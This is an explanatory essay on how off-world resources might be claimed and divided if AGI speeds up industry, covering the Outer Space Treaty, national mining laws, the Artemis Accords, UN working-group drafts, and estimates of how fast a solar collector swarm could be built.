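# Governing space resources after AGI: claims, settlement and the division of the cosmos

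## Why space governance became an AGI question

Space governance consists of the rules, principles and standards for activities in outer space. Its legal core is a handful of United Nations treaties, the most important of which is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Governments drafted that treaty when spaceflight consisted of a few missions by a few states. The field still deals mostly with issues close to Earth, such as crowded orbits, debris, anti-satellite weapons, and whether a company may own what it mines on the Moon.

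Since 2025, some researchers have argued that advanced AI could speed up science and industry so much that mining, power generation and settlement beyond Earth arrive within years or decades, before anyone has agreed who may take what. Their argument concerns off-world resources, meaning matter, energy, orbits and sites anywhere from low Earth orbit to other galaxies.

Part of this concern predates the current wave of AI and developed within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Tobias Baumann wrote about space governance on the EA Forum in January 2020. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation within the movement, published Fin Moorhouse's profile *Space governance*. He described two ways in which early rules could shape settlement. People might spread slowly, over a century or more, and carry founding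 documents with them, much as the United States kept its constitution while its population grew more than a hundredfold. Or small, very fast probes might carry blueprints, build settlements on arrival and copy themselves, so that one short burst of launches settles most of the places anyone will ever settle.

Moorhouse called the case "very speculative". The profile's reasons for acting now were mostly falling launch costs (from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy), growing worry about security in orbit, and outdated treaties. None of these makes self-replicating probes likely soon, and the argument from AGI is meant to explain why they might be.

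### AGI and the two explosions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a more precise threshold from Morris and colleagues. Under that threshold, AI must outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, and he and Moorhouse both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence.

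An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research, which produces systems that are better at that research. For this loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. Otherwise, progress fades after an initial burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse think evidence from other kinds of software mildly favours a self-accelerating loop, and they put the chance of one at roughly even.

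Their wider argument does not depend on the loop. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In March 2025 they estimated that the research effort of AI systems was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was rising about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running them about tenfold. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the total starts to grow at closer to the AI rate. They estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take a 600-fold rise in research effort, allowing for later discoveries requiring more effort than early ones and for researchers who work in parallel getting in each other's way. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold over the decade.

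Research also needs experiments, equipment and manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection, round their requirement up to a thousandfold, and add another factor of ten to cover it, which still leaves a wide margin. But the factor of ten is a guess, and extra thinking can't speed up progress that is strictly limited by a slow experiment. Their better reply is that average progress can be very fast even if some fields stand still, since mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy science depend less on laboratory work. This reply is weaker for space industry, which depends on building and flying hardware.

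There is now some evidence of how far AI has taken over AI research. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents managed all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Forecasts of what comes next differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey expected AGI around 2050, if it comes this century at all.

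An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production, driven by AI and robots building more robots and factories. Machines have replaced human labour in many tasks before without causing such growth, because people were still needed somewhere in the process. Without more workers to run them, extra machines added less and less output. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all of the remaining work, an industrial base could extract its own materials, make its own parts and assemble its own successors. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output might then double every few years or even months, depending heavily on how quickly factories can copy themselves.

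Growth like that would reach Earth's limits fairly soon. Human energy production equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, so it could grow ten-thousandfold, or about thirteen doublings, before it matched all of that sunlight. Other energy sources would not remove the limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. To keep doubling, an economy would have to put most of its industry off Earth.

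### What could be won beyond Earth

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is what falls on a disc the size of the planet at its distance from the Sun. Dividing one by the other gives

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹,

so Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* has "around two-billionths", which is several times too high.) A company whose collectors caught a single billionth of the Sun's light would already have more than twice the energy of all the sunlight on Earth. Matter follows the same pattern less dramatically, since materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids, the Moon and the other planets.

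The first of MacAskill and Moorhouse's two reasons for caring about space governance is that resources elsewhere in the solar system could let one country or company outgrow all the others. Rivals normally catch up with a leader in technology. But if the leader uses its advantage to take these resources first, its economy grows on a base that nobody else has, and its temporary lead becomes permanent. It can do this without fighting anyone or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

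MacAskill and Moorhouse compare seizing space resources with the expansion of Russia, which used better military technology to grow its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900. The modern Russian state still draws power from that land. The comparison is useful for showing how long such gains can last, but it is weaker on how a country would make them in space. Russia took inhabited land by force, and the inhabitants had every reason to resist. Nobody lives on an asteroid, so a country could seize one without the harm that usually provokes a response. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse attach so much importance to clear law. If exclusive seizure plainly broke an international rule, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could.

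The energy ratio measures how much there is to gain, but not how long collecting it would take or whether whoever started first could keep others out.

Their other reason is that nearly all the resources anyone can ever use lie outside the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within the reachable universe, the part that a probe leaving now at close to the speed of light could ever reach. Each holds around 100 billion stars, which makes about 10²¹ stars in all. A mission to one of them would need to carry information and enough machinery to start building on arrival, but not living people.

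The energy required is surprisingly small. Bringing one kilogram to 99% of the speed of light takes about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, so ten billion one-kilogram probes, one for each galaxy, need about 5.5 × 10²⁷ joules. The Sun emits that much in about fifteen seconds, which is consistent with the paper's estimate of less than a minute. This minimum assumes perfect engines and no fuel for slowing down at the destination. A working system might need many times more energy, but even a million times more would equal less than half a year of the Sun's output. At that speed, probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years.

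On this view, the matter is urgent because of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a settled star system would probably be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settled a system first would keep it, and the first allocation of the stars would be permanent. However, Jordan Stone, a researcher on space governance, thinks that competition for other star systems matters little, though he says he may be in a minority. He worries far more about who builds the large power stations around the Sun.

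### From one argument to a short list of worries

The March 2025 paper treats space as one of about ten "grand challenges" that an intelligence explosion would raise, alongside AI takeover, new weapons and the rights of digital minds. MacAskill returned to the subject in August 2025 in *How to Make the Future Better*, the last essay in Forethought's Better Futures series. He repeats both reasons and predicts that, if nobody acts, allocation will probably follow a first-come rule, "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to reach a resource holds it indefinitely. He considers this very unlikely to be the best approach.

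MacAskill also suggests that the matter has drawn little interest because people who make space policy do not seriously discuss large-scale expansion, which they presumably see as vanishingly unlikely within ten to thirty years. By the time they change their minds, settlement may be only a few years away. He proposes measures, mostly ways to delay the grab for space resources or to make it depend on international agreement. But he says he has no good answers to the harder question of who should get what, including whether every living person should have an equal share and how to treat future generations, digital people, and those who have no wish to own a distant star.

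In October 2025 MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement to adopt a good transition to a post-AGI society as one of its main purposes. He only lists space governance among other neglected areas, such as AI welfare and the concentration of power, and refers readers to the March paper and the August essay for the argument.

### A very small field

Part of that case is that few people work on the subject. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance of all kinds. It counted fewer than five who took a longtermist view, which gives great weight to the far future, and thought their combined work might amount to no more than one full-time job. Jordan Stone recalls in *Space Governance is not a cause area* (2025) that the subject was in fashion for a while and two organisations started up, but the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX removed some of the funding,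 and many of the people moved to AI safety or to work on risks of extreme suffering. In a forum comment posted no later than December 2025, Stone put the longtermist total at about three full-time equivalents, spread over the 10 to 15 people who usually appear on lists of the field.

Forethought then ran a six-month fellowship in 2026. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* gives its size as three full-time scholars, with one or two further full-time equivalents of support and research, including experts in space law. While it ran, the fellowship was larger than Stone's estimate of the whole field. It has since ended. In *JordanStone's quick takes*, Stone announced that he and Chase Hamilton, a space lawyer, were setting up a separate organisation, partly because space lawyers and officials know space well but hardly know AI, and the reverse is true of Forethought's usual readers.

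A field can also be small because little can be done in it. David T, a commenter who may direct research grants towards the subject, replied to Stone's 2025 post that the problem is tractability more than neglect. He pointed out that everyone in the field already knows testing anti-satellite weapons is a terrible idea, and great powers have tested them anyway. His examples come from the part of the field that has hundreds of specialists, so a few more people thinking about post-AGI claims could still be useful. But the examples suggest that good analysis will not be enough, because the states that would have to hold back are the ones that ignored the existing consensus.

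Forethought ranks a space governance institute seventh of eight on a project list ordered roughly by enthusiasm. It is "much less confident" that this work matters at present than it is about the other projects, because space may not become important until an intelligence explosion is well advanced, when superintelligent advisers might be able to do the work better and faster. Stone replies that if AGI arrives closer to 2060 than to 2030, mining on the Moon or the asteroids may already be under way, and whoever controls that industry would enter the explosion with an advantage that no adviser could simply undo. On that reasoning, early work on space is more valuable if AI progress is slow. If progress is fast, the case for early work is weaker and rests on the few decisions that governments might take before advanced AI can help them.

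Anyone writing or judging a rule for off-world resources first needs to know what current law permits, because a seizure that already breaks the Outer Space Treaty calls for enforcement, while one that the treaty permits calls for a new rule. The next questions are how fast expansion would happen, which determines how long there is to write the rule, and whether an early lead would last, which determines how much damage a late rule would do and so which decisions cannot wait. The remaining questions are whether to delay expansion or agree on how to share its proceeds, how to enforce either choice across light years, and which governments could be persuaded to adopt it.

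## Finding out what current space law permits

The Outer Space Treaty has seventeen short articles. It came into force in October 1967, and Wikipedia's article *Outer Space Treaty* counts 118 parties, including all the major space powers. Four later treaties add detail on rescue, liability, registration and the Moon, but few states have joined the one on the Moon. Anyone asking whether a state or a company may take an asteroid, or a thousand of them, has to work mostly from the 1967 text.

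### What the treaty requires

Under Article I, every state may explore and use outer space "without discrimination of any kind" and has free access to all areas of celestial bodies. The article also requires states to use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, and makes exploration and use "the province of all mankind". Developing countries often read this language as a duty to share. But the treaty has no formula or procedure for sharing, and the spacefaring states have generally read the same language as a statement of purpose.

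Article II of the Outer Space Treaty is the most important provision in arguments about claims. It makes outer space "not subject to national appropriation" by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (text from the website of the FAA, the American launch regulator). The ban covers all of outer space, including empty orbits and everything beyond the solar system. It also rules out the argument, used by colonising states for centuries, that whoever occupies and works a piece of land comes to own it.

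Article IV bars states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. On celestial bodies, it also bars military bases, tests of any kind of weapon and military manoeuvres. Neither rule covers conventional weapons in open space. A state could not lawfully fortify an asteroid, but it could station conventionally armed satellites beside one, subject to the United Nations Charter's limits on the use of force, which Article III extends to space.

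Article VI is a compromise between Soviet negotiators, who wanted to reserve space for governments, and American negotiators, who wanted room for private firms. It allows firms to operate in space but makes each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" there, including private ones. "The appropriate State Party" must authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. Most space lawyers conclude that a company cannot own a lunar crater either, since a state that upheld its claim would be appropriating the crater on the company's behalf.

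Under Article VII, a state is liable for damage by a space object if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes that state pay for damage on the ground regardless of fault, but for damage in space the victim has to show fault. Under Article VIII, the state that registered an object keeps jurisdiction over it, and sending an object into space or building it on a celestial body does not change who owns it. Someone who owns a refinery on the Moon therefore still owns the refinery, but does not own the ground under it.

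Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges states to act with "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other parties, to avoid harmful contamination, and to consult before any activity that might seriously interfere with another party's. A state that has consulted in good faith can go ahead even if the other side objects.

Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave on one year's written notice, without giving a reason. A state that left would still face the argument that Article II has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they belong to the treaty. Many space lawyers hold that view, but no court has ruled on it.

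Governments had no space mining companies to consider when they wrote the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, and it leaves basic questions about mining unresolved. It doesn't define a celestial body, so it doesn't distinguish Jupiter from a ten-metre rock. It has no rule on who owns material once someone has dug it up, and no mechanism for dividing the proceeds. It also doesn't create a court to settle disputes. States can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both accept its jurisdiction, and the claims commission in the Liability Convention issues only recommendations unless both sides agree to treat its award as binding.

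### Whether taking material appropriates it

Suppose a company digs up lunar soil and sells it. Those who defend the sale argue that Article II applies to places and not to material removed from them, just as nobody may own the high seas but a trawler's crew own the fish they catch. They also argue that the freedom to use space would be nearly useless if nobody could keep what they took, because a crew that drinks lunar water or burns lunar propellant uses it up. The Secure World Foundation (2021), a non-profit that works on space policy, told the United Nations that using resources is a fundamental part of exploration and critical for any long-term human presence.

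Defenders can also point to decades of practice. American astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of Moon rock, Soviet probes about a third of a kilogram, and Chinese probes nearly 3.7 kilograms since 2020. The three governments have treated these samples as theirs to keep, lend or give away, and in 1993 Sotheby's sold three Soviet grains to a private buyer for $442,500. Other governments did not protest. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties' practice can count as evidence of a treaty's meaning if it shows that they agree on it.

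The best argument on the other side starts from the words "by means of use", which would be redundant if Article II covered only formal claims to territory. If a state's companies may own every tonne they remove, the state could acquire a whole celestial body piece by piece. A miner's title also has value only because a government will enforce it against rivals, so on this view a government that grants titles to pieces of the Moon is exercising the authority that Article II denies it. The Apollo samples are weak evidence for a right to mine, because they were small amounts taken for research. The law of the sea gives miners little support, since it lets crews keep the fish they catch but puts deep seabed minerals under an international authority.

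Most governments that have stated a view find the case for ownership stronger when the quantities are small. A ban on keeping anything would put a lunar base in breach as soon as its crew drank water from local ice. The argument that extraction amounts to appropriation by instalments gets stronger as the scale increases. Supporters of extraction usually say that it does not "inherently" constitute national appropriation, which leaves open the possibility that some extraction does. Governments have never agreed on where that begins. This is a problem if self-replicating industry multiplies its output many times over, because it would pass any plausible threshold soon after it started.

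The United Nations (2025) report on that year's session of the Legal Subcommittee, where governments discuss space law, does not name speakers, but it shows roughly how opinion divides. Several delegations backed the "inherently" formula. Among the others, one held that no state, private entity or individual could claim sovereign or exclusive ownership of celestial bodies or their resources, and another that resources are an integral part of outer space and therefore fall under the treaty. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, has taken a position somewhere between these. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, held in April 2026, the group expressed concern about national laws that allow exploitation for profit and asked the subcommittee to work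 out how such laws fit with the treaty, but it did not call extraction unlawful.

### National laws and the Artemis Accords

Four countries have passed laws on space resources without waiting for the international legal question to be settled. Under an American act of 2015, a citizen who recovers a resource from an asteroid or elsewhere in space may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, consistent with the international obligations of the United States. The act also disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg's 2017 law declares in its first article that space resources can be owned, and requires companies to get government authorisation for their missions. In 2019 the United Arab Emirates began requiring permits to extract and trade space resources. Under Japan's 2021 act, a licensed company owns what it extracts in line with a government-approved plan. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova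 conclude in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities* that all four laws in effect secure ownership for companies.

Under all four national laws, a company gets title to the ore it extracts but no exclusive right to the ground, so a rival may land nearby and dig into the same deposit. The courts of the granting state will uphold that title, but other states may decline to.

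There has been little actual practice. In 2025 Luxembourg told the Legal Subcommittee about the first authorisation under its law, for a small rover, Tenacious, that was meant to collect lunar soil for sale to NASA for $5,000. The lander carrying the rover crashed that June. The United States had not yet decided who would supervise such missions. At the April 2026 session it held an event, listed in *Legal Subcommittee* (2026) by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), on how it proposes to authorise new commercial activities in space. Until it decides who will supervise them, an American mining company would have a statutory right to its ore but no obvious agency to provide the supervision that Article VI requires.

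The Artemis Accords extended the American reading to other governments. NASA and seven other space agencies signed them in October 2020, and *The Artemis Accords* (Bartóki-Gönczy and Nagy, 2023) reprints the text. By February 2026 more than 60 countries had joined, according to the Emirati state news agency WAM (*UAE leads the international expert group on space situational awareness*, 2026). Neither China nor Russia has signed. The Accords are political commitments about civil exploration and create no legal obligations. In the section on resources, the signatories affirm that extraction does not in itself breach Article II's ban on appropriation. Their signatures are good evidence of how they read Article II, but cannot settle its meaning for the treaty's other parties.

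The section on safety zones matters more in the long run. A safety zone is an area around an operation where its operator asks others to give notice and coordinate so that, for example, a lander's exhaust does not sandblast a solar array. Signatories promise to base a zone's size on reasonable engineering grounds, to end the zone when the operation ends, and to respect free access. Such a zone is a sensible way to carry out Article IX, but it becomes a problem if the operator turns visitors away or the operation never ends.

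*The peaks of eternal light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016) describes how a state could gain sole use of part of the Moon with a single telescope, without claiming any territory. A few ridges near the lunar south pole, about one square kilometre in total, get sunlight almost all the time. If a state laid a delicate solar telescope along one of them, other states would have to avoid disturbing the experiment and so could not use the ridge. Diplomats could probably resolve a case involving one telescope, but it shows that the duty not to interfere, which exists to protect everyone, favours whoever arrives first.

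### The Moon Agreement

The United Nations had already tried to fill the gap on resources with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and applies the same rules to other bodies in the solar system. No state, company or person may own resources "in place". When exploitation is about to become feasible, the parties must negotiate an international regime that shares the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploration. In the meantime, scientific missions may use local materials in quantities appropriate to support their work.

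Seventeen states belong to the Moon Agreement, and none of them has launched people into space on its own rockets. The agreement's terms explain much of this. States that joined would be accepting a sharing system before anyone had written its rates, voting rules or institutions, while states that stayed out kept every freedom in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. In the United States, space enthusiasts and companies lobbied against the agreement in 1980, arguing that common ownership would kill investment, and the government never signed. Saudi Arabia joined the Artemis Accords in 2022 and left the Moon Agreement in January 2024. In April 2026 it told the Legal Subcommittee that it had drafted national rules on extracting space resources.

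The agreement still has supporters. One delegation argued in 2025 that it could provide a flexible basis for rules covering both members and non-members. But the states most likely to start mining rejected it, even though mining was then a distant prospect and a promise to share would have required them to give up almost nothing.

### The United Nations working group

Countries are negotiating rules on space resources in the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a group under the Legal Subcommittee has until 2027 to finish its "initial recommended principles". If the full committee agrees, the General Assembly may adopt them as a resolution.

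The July 2025 *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by the group's chair and vice-chair (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), sorts its material by how much agreement there was. One part contains the provisions on which there seemed to be a common understanding in general terms. Under these provisions, states may conduct resource activities freely, but must preserve free access and must not appropriate any part of space. They must authorise private operations beforehand, supervise them, and report on their nature, location and results. They must also restore the sites they have worked, as far as practicable. Square brackets throughout this part mark disputed wording, including a sentence under which the principles would have no binding force.

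The other part contains the provisions that lack a common understanding, and these would decide most disputes. They include the clause that extraction does not inherently constitute appropriation, the right to set up temporary safety zones, and a duty to avoid exhausting a deposit or destroying a celestial body. There are also duties to announce a project and consult the states it may affect before starting. A long list of subjects is left for later, including benefit sharing, licensing, liability and dispute settlement. In October 2025, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) still listed the extraction clause as unresolved.

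The governments are more divided over money than over wording. At one meeting, the Group of 77 said that developing countries must not lose out on the benefits of space resources and that any approach must be equitable. Later in that meeting, the American delegate called talks about sharing benefits from resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale "counterproductive", because technical uncertainty is high and early rules might hinder development. This argument has some merit for a conventional lunar industry, whose costs and profits nobody can estimate. It's much weaker if industry could grow explosively, because by the time there are profits to share, the states that hold them may no longer need anyone's consent. One member has also proposed a special international body to ensure compliance, which goes well beyond anything the United States has accepted.

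According to the UN transcript of the April 2026 meeting that closed the group's session, Freeland and Ahmed were to circulate a consolidated draft in all official UN languages by early September. Up to six more meetings were to follow, the first on 24 September, with the aim of reaching consensus by 2027. The group therefore enters its final year with a draft but no agreed text. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese government, which has made its own submission to the group, published a broader statement, *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance*. The statement, as printed by Global Times (2026), argues that the law increasingly lags behind activity in space and calls for new rules based on general consensus.

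Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, expect the principles to win broad support as a compromise that leaves the fundamental disagreements in place. That seems right, because governments can all sign a text that forbids appropriation without defining the term. Such a text would still be useful for reporting and consultation, but it would not settle whether an operator holding ten million tonnes of asteroid metal lawfully owns it.

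### Five test cases

A tonne of lunar ice is the easiest case. NASA scientists used radar data from India's Chandrayaan-1 orbiter to estimate that there are at least 600 million tonnes near the Moon's north pole, so taking one tonne deprives nobody. A state or a licensed company may land, drill, and use the ice for drinking water or propellant, but it may not claim the crater or refuse access to others. It is unsettled whether every other state must recognise the title if the ice is sold, though few governments would object over a single tonne. An operator that took one tonne in its first year and doubled its take every year would exhaust the whole estimated deposit in about 29 years, and faster doubling would shorten that time in proportion. At some point this lawful use would become the appropriation of a resource that everyone has a right to reach, but the treaty doesn't specify the quantity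 at which that happens.

The text is harder to apply to an asteroid that its finder consumes entirely. A rock ten metres across has a mass of about a thousand tonnes, and a spacecraft could in principle enclose it in a bag. In 2023 NASA gave TransAstra a contract for an inflatable device to "envelop a noncooperative object". *Resource extraction in outer space* links that contract to the right of capture in American law, under which landowners may keep the oil or gas that comes up through their own wells, even if some of it flowed in from under a neighbour's land. On that analogy, whoever captures the rock owns it. The American act of 2015 grants ownership of the resources found on or within an asteroid but not of the asteroid itself, a distinction that disappears when the whole asteroid is extracted as resources.

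On the other hand, consuming a celestial body leaves nothing for other states to have free access to. If the rock counts as a celestial body, consuming it breaches Article II on any reading that takes "by means of use" seriously. If it's just a loose object, taking it resembles taking a sample. The answer therefore depends on a definition that the law lacks. The United Nations draft has a clause against destroying a celestial body, but that clause is still in dispute. The less contested duty to restore a site "to the greatest extent practicable" would be meaningless, as there would be no site left. In practice, governments would probably tolerate the loss of a boulder, since the solar system has enormous numbers of them. The argument that consumption amounts to appropriation would be very strong for Ceres, which is about 940 kilometres across and holds roughly a third of the asteroid belt's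 mass.

The law handles this issue worst in the case of solar collectors. The best orbits for them are close to the Sun, where light is more concentrated. To catch a billionth of the Sun's output, a company would need about 280 million square kilometres of collectors at Earth's distance, more than half the planet's surface area. At a tenth of that distance, it would need 2.8 million, roughly the area of Argentina. Anyone may put a collector there, and it remains its owner's property, under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. But no one may own the orbit, because Article II covers empty space too.

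But a company that fills the close orbits doesn't need to own them to deter later arrivals, who would risk collisions or be shaded. Article IX would require consultation, which can end without agreement. The Liability Convention is unlikely to help either, because it defines damage as death, injury, or the loss of or damage to property, and lost sunlight isn't clearly any of these. A state could argue that a swarm dense enough to exclude others amounts to appropriation "by means of occupation". This argument is reasonable but has no precedent, as satellites have long held orbits near Earth without anyone treating that as a breach. The working group may not even take up the matter, because its draft contains bracketed words that would exclude orbits and solar energy from the definition of space resources.

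The Outer Space Treaty covers a probe sent to settle another star system, since nothing in Article II limits it to the solar system, as the Moon Agreement is limited. A state may therefore launch such a probe, or let a company do so, but may not claim the planets it reaches. Article VI is harder to satisfy because it requires states to authorise private missions and supervise them continuously. A signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a government would wait about eight and a half years for a response from the probe, which hardly seems like continuing supervision. An opponent of the launch could argue that a state may not authorise a mission it cannot supervise, and the article's wording gives that argument some support. A supporter could reply that the state supervises the mission by checking the probe's design and instructions before launch, as states already do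 for deep-space missions that must operate on their own for hours.

After arriving, the settlers or machines might also set up their own government. No existing state would then have appropriated anything, and the new state would not be a party to the Outer Space Treaty. Alternatively, the launching state might give notice of withdrawal under Article XVI on the day of launch. The treaty would cease to bind it a year later, more than three years before a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light reached even the nearest star. Customary law might still apply, but no one on Earth could enforce it there in time to matter.

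Space law is also unclear about which state must supervise an AI-run operation with no clear home state. Suppose a company registers in one country, launches from another, hands control of its mining machines to an AI system, and then dissolves. At least one state remains liable for the original machines, because every launch from Earth involves a launching state and that liability does not expire. But the treaty assigns supervision to "the appropriate State Party" without defining the phrase, and the July 2025 draft repeats it with no explanation. The country of registration, the launching country and the country where the controllers worked could all qualify, and each has a reason to say that another is responsible.

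The machines then build more machines out of an asteroid. Nobody launched the new machines into outer space, so the rules on liability and registration, which concern launched objects, do not clearly apply to them. A court could treat them as successors of the originals, much as it treats a repaired ship as the same ship, though that argument weakens after many generations. Article II prohibits "national" appropriation, and an operation without a nation falls outside its literal words. The drafters probably never meant to permit this, since Article VI is meant to make a state responsible for every private actor, but they had no rule for an actor without a state. At sea, a warship may board a vessel that has no nationality, but space law has no equivalent. The nearest provision, Article XII, only lets parties visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies on a basis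 of reciprocity, which a stateless machine cannot offer.

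## Estimating how fast industry could spread beyond Earth

How long governments have to write the missing rules depends on when somebody could build the things those rules would cover, such as large collectors around the Sun. Estimates of that date tend to share one structure. Somebody delivers a starter factory, or seed, to a body such as an asteroid. The seed mines local material and makes more machinery, including copies of itself, so the total mass of industry doubles at a regular interval. The time it takes to reach a given size is then

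T = T₀ + D × log₂(M ÷ m),

where T₀ is the number of years before the seed starts work, D is the doubling time, m is the mass of the seed and M is the mass of the finished industry. A thousandfold error in M or m changes the answer by only ten doublings, while an error in D multiplies everything after the plus sign. Launch costs mostly affect T₀ and m. Energy, waste heat and scarce materials affect D, which is why arguments about speed are mostly arguments about D.

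### Taking Mercury apart

The usual starting point is a calculation by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They were working on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens, and wanted to show that a civilisation only a little ahead of ours could start settling the whole reachable universe. They used exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. But they expected self-replicating machines and AI "over the next few millennia", so they were not making a forecast for this century. The argument from AGI uses their construction schedule with an earlier start date.

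Their plan needs a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture a sizeable share of its output. Mercury, which is close to the Sun and rich in iron, would supply the material. If half of its 3.3 × 10²³ kg became reflectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, they could completely surround the Sun with 3.92 kg of material per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick.

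Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They assume that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and that a tenth of this power is used to launch rock off the planet, which takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest is used for processing or lost. Turning the rock into collectors and placing them in the right orbits takes five years. New collectors then power more mining. In their model, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Processing the final load of rock would bring the time to complete the swarm to about 36 years.

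The model's collector area doubles about every eight months, since growing from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ in 36 years takes about 55 doublings. Mistaking the five years for the doubling time would make the model look very cautious. A square kilometre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts. After both deductions, 0.3 gigawatts is left for launching, enough to lift about a million tonnes a year. Half of that would make roughly 135 square kilometres of new collector, so a collector supplies the launch energy for its own replacement in under three days, and the rest of the doubling time is spent waiting.

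The model reaches that rate partly by leaving out the mass of the launchers, refineries and collector factories, which would also have to multiply many trillions of times. It includes energy for processing, but cooling comes up only as a concern about the planet's core. Armstrong and Sandberg say the details are not all that important as long as the feedback loop works, because exponential growth completes the project in a few cycles. This is fair for most details, but heat limits how much work machines can do on the planet, however many collectors are in orbit.

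By a rough calculation, pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or 1.4 × 10²² watts over four years. If the launchers also released just a tenth of that power as heat at the surface, each square metre would have to radiate about 19 million watts. That requires a temperature of around 4,300 kelvin, well above iron's boiling point of about 3,100 kelvin. If engineers needed to keep the surface at 1,000 kelvin, the same waste heat would take more than 1,300 years to escape. They could build radiators high above the ground or let the departing rock carry heat away, so neither figure is a firm limit. But finishing in four years would need a cooling system on a planetary scale, and the model doesn't include one.

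### Asteroids and a range of 20 to 60 years

Jordan Stone thinks nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury. He has rebuilt the model to test mining asteroids, placing the swarm much closer to the Sun, accounting for refining, and changing how long each collector takes to build. Asteroids avoid most of the heat problem because they have very little gravity and far more surface per tonne than a planet.

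The main asteroid belt also holds much less material, about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, which is under 1% of Mercury's mass. If half of it went into a complete swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, the collectors could weigh only 28 grams per square metre, about 140 times less than in the Mercury plan. That isn't absurd, since Armstrong and Sandberg expected a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, stretched over struts. At a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere would have 15 times less area, so the collectors could be 15 times heavier per square metre, but they would also run much hotter.

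Stone concludes from this work that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build, and that construction could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when AGI arrives. When a reader asked where the range came from, he agreed that the post did not justify it well and called it the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the question. He has not published the model because it's unfinished and because he is unsure whether it would be dangerous to show that swarms are easier to build than people thought. His caution may be reasonable, but nobody else can check the range without the model, so it should be treated as one informed guess.

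A group would not have to finish a swarm to have an enormous amount of power. A thousandth of the Sun's output is

0.001 × 3.8 × 10²⁶ W = 3.8 × 10²³ W.

A thousandth of the Sun's output is about 2.2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and some 20 billion times the power people now produce. Collectors that were one-third efficient would still supply about 7 billion times current production. Reaching that point would take most of the time needed to build the full swarm, since a thousandth is only ten doublings short of the whole. The value of such a lead would depend on whether others could still follow.

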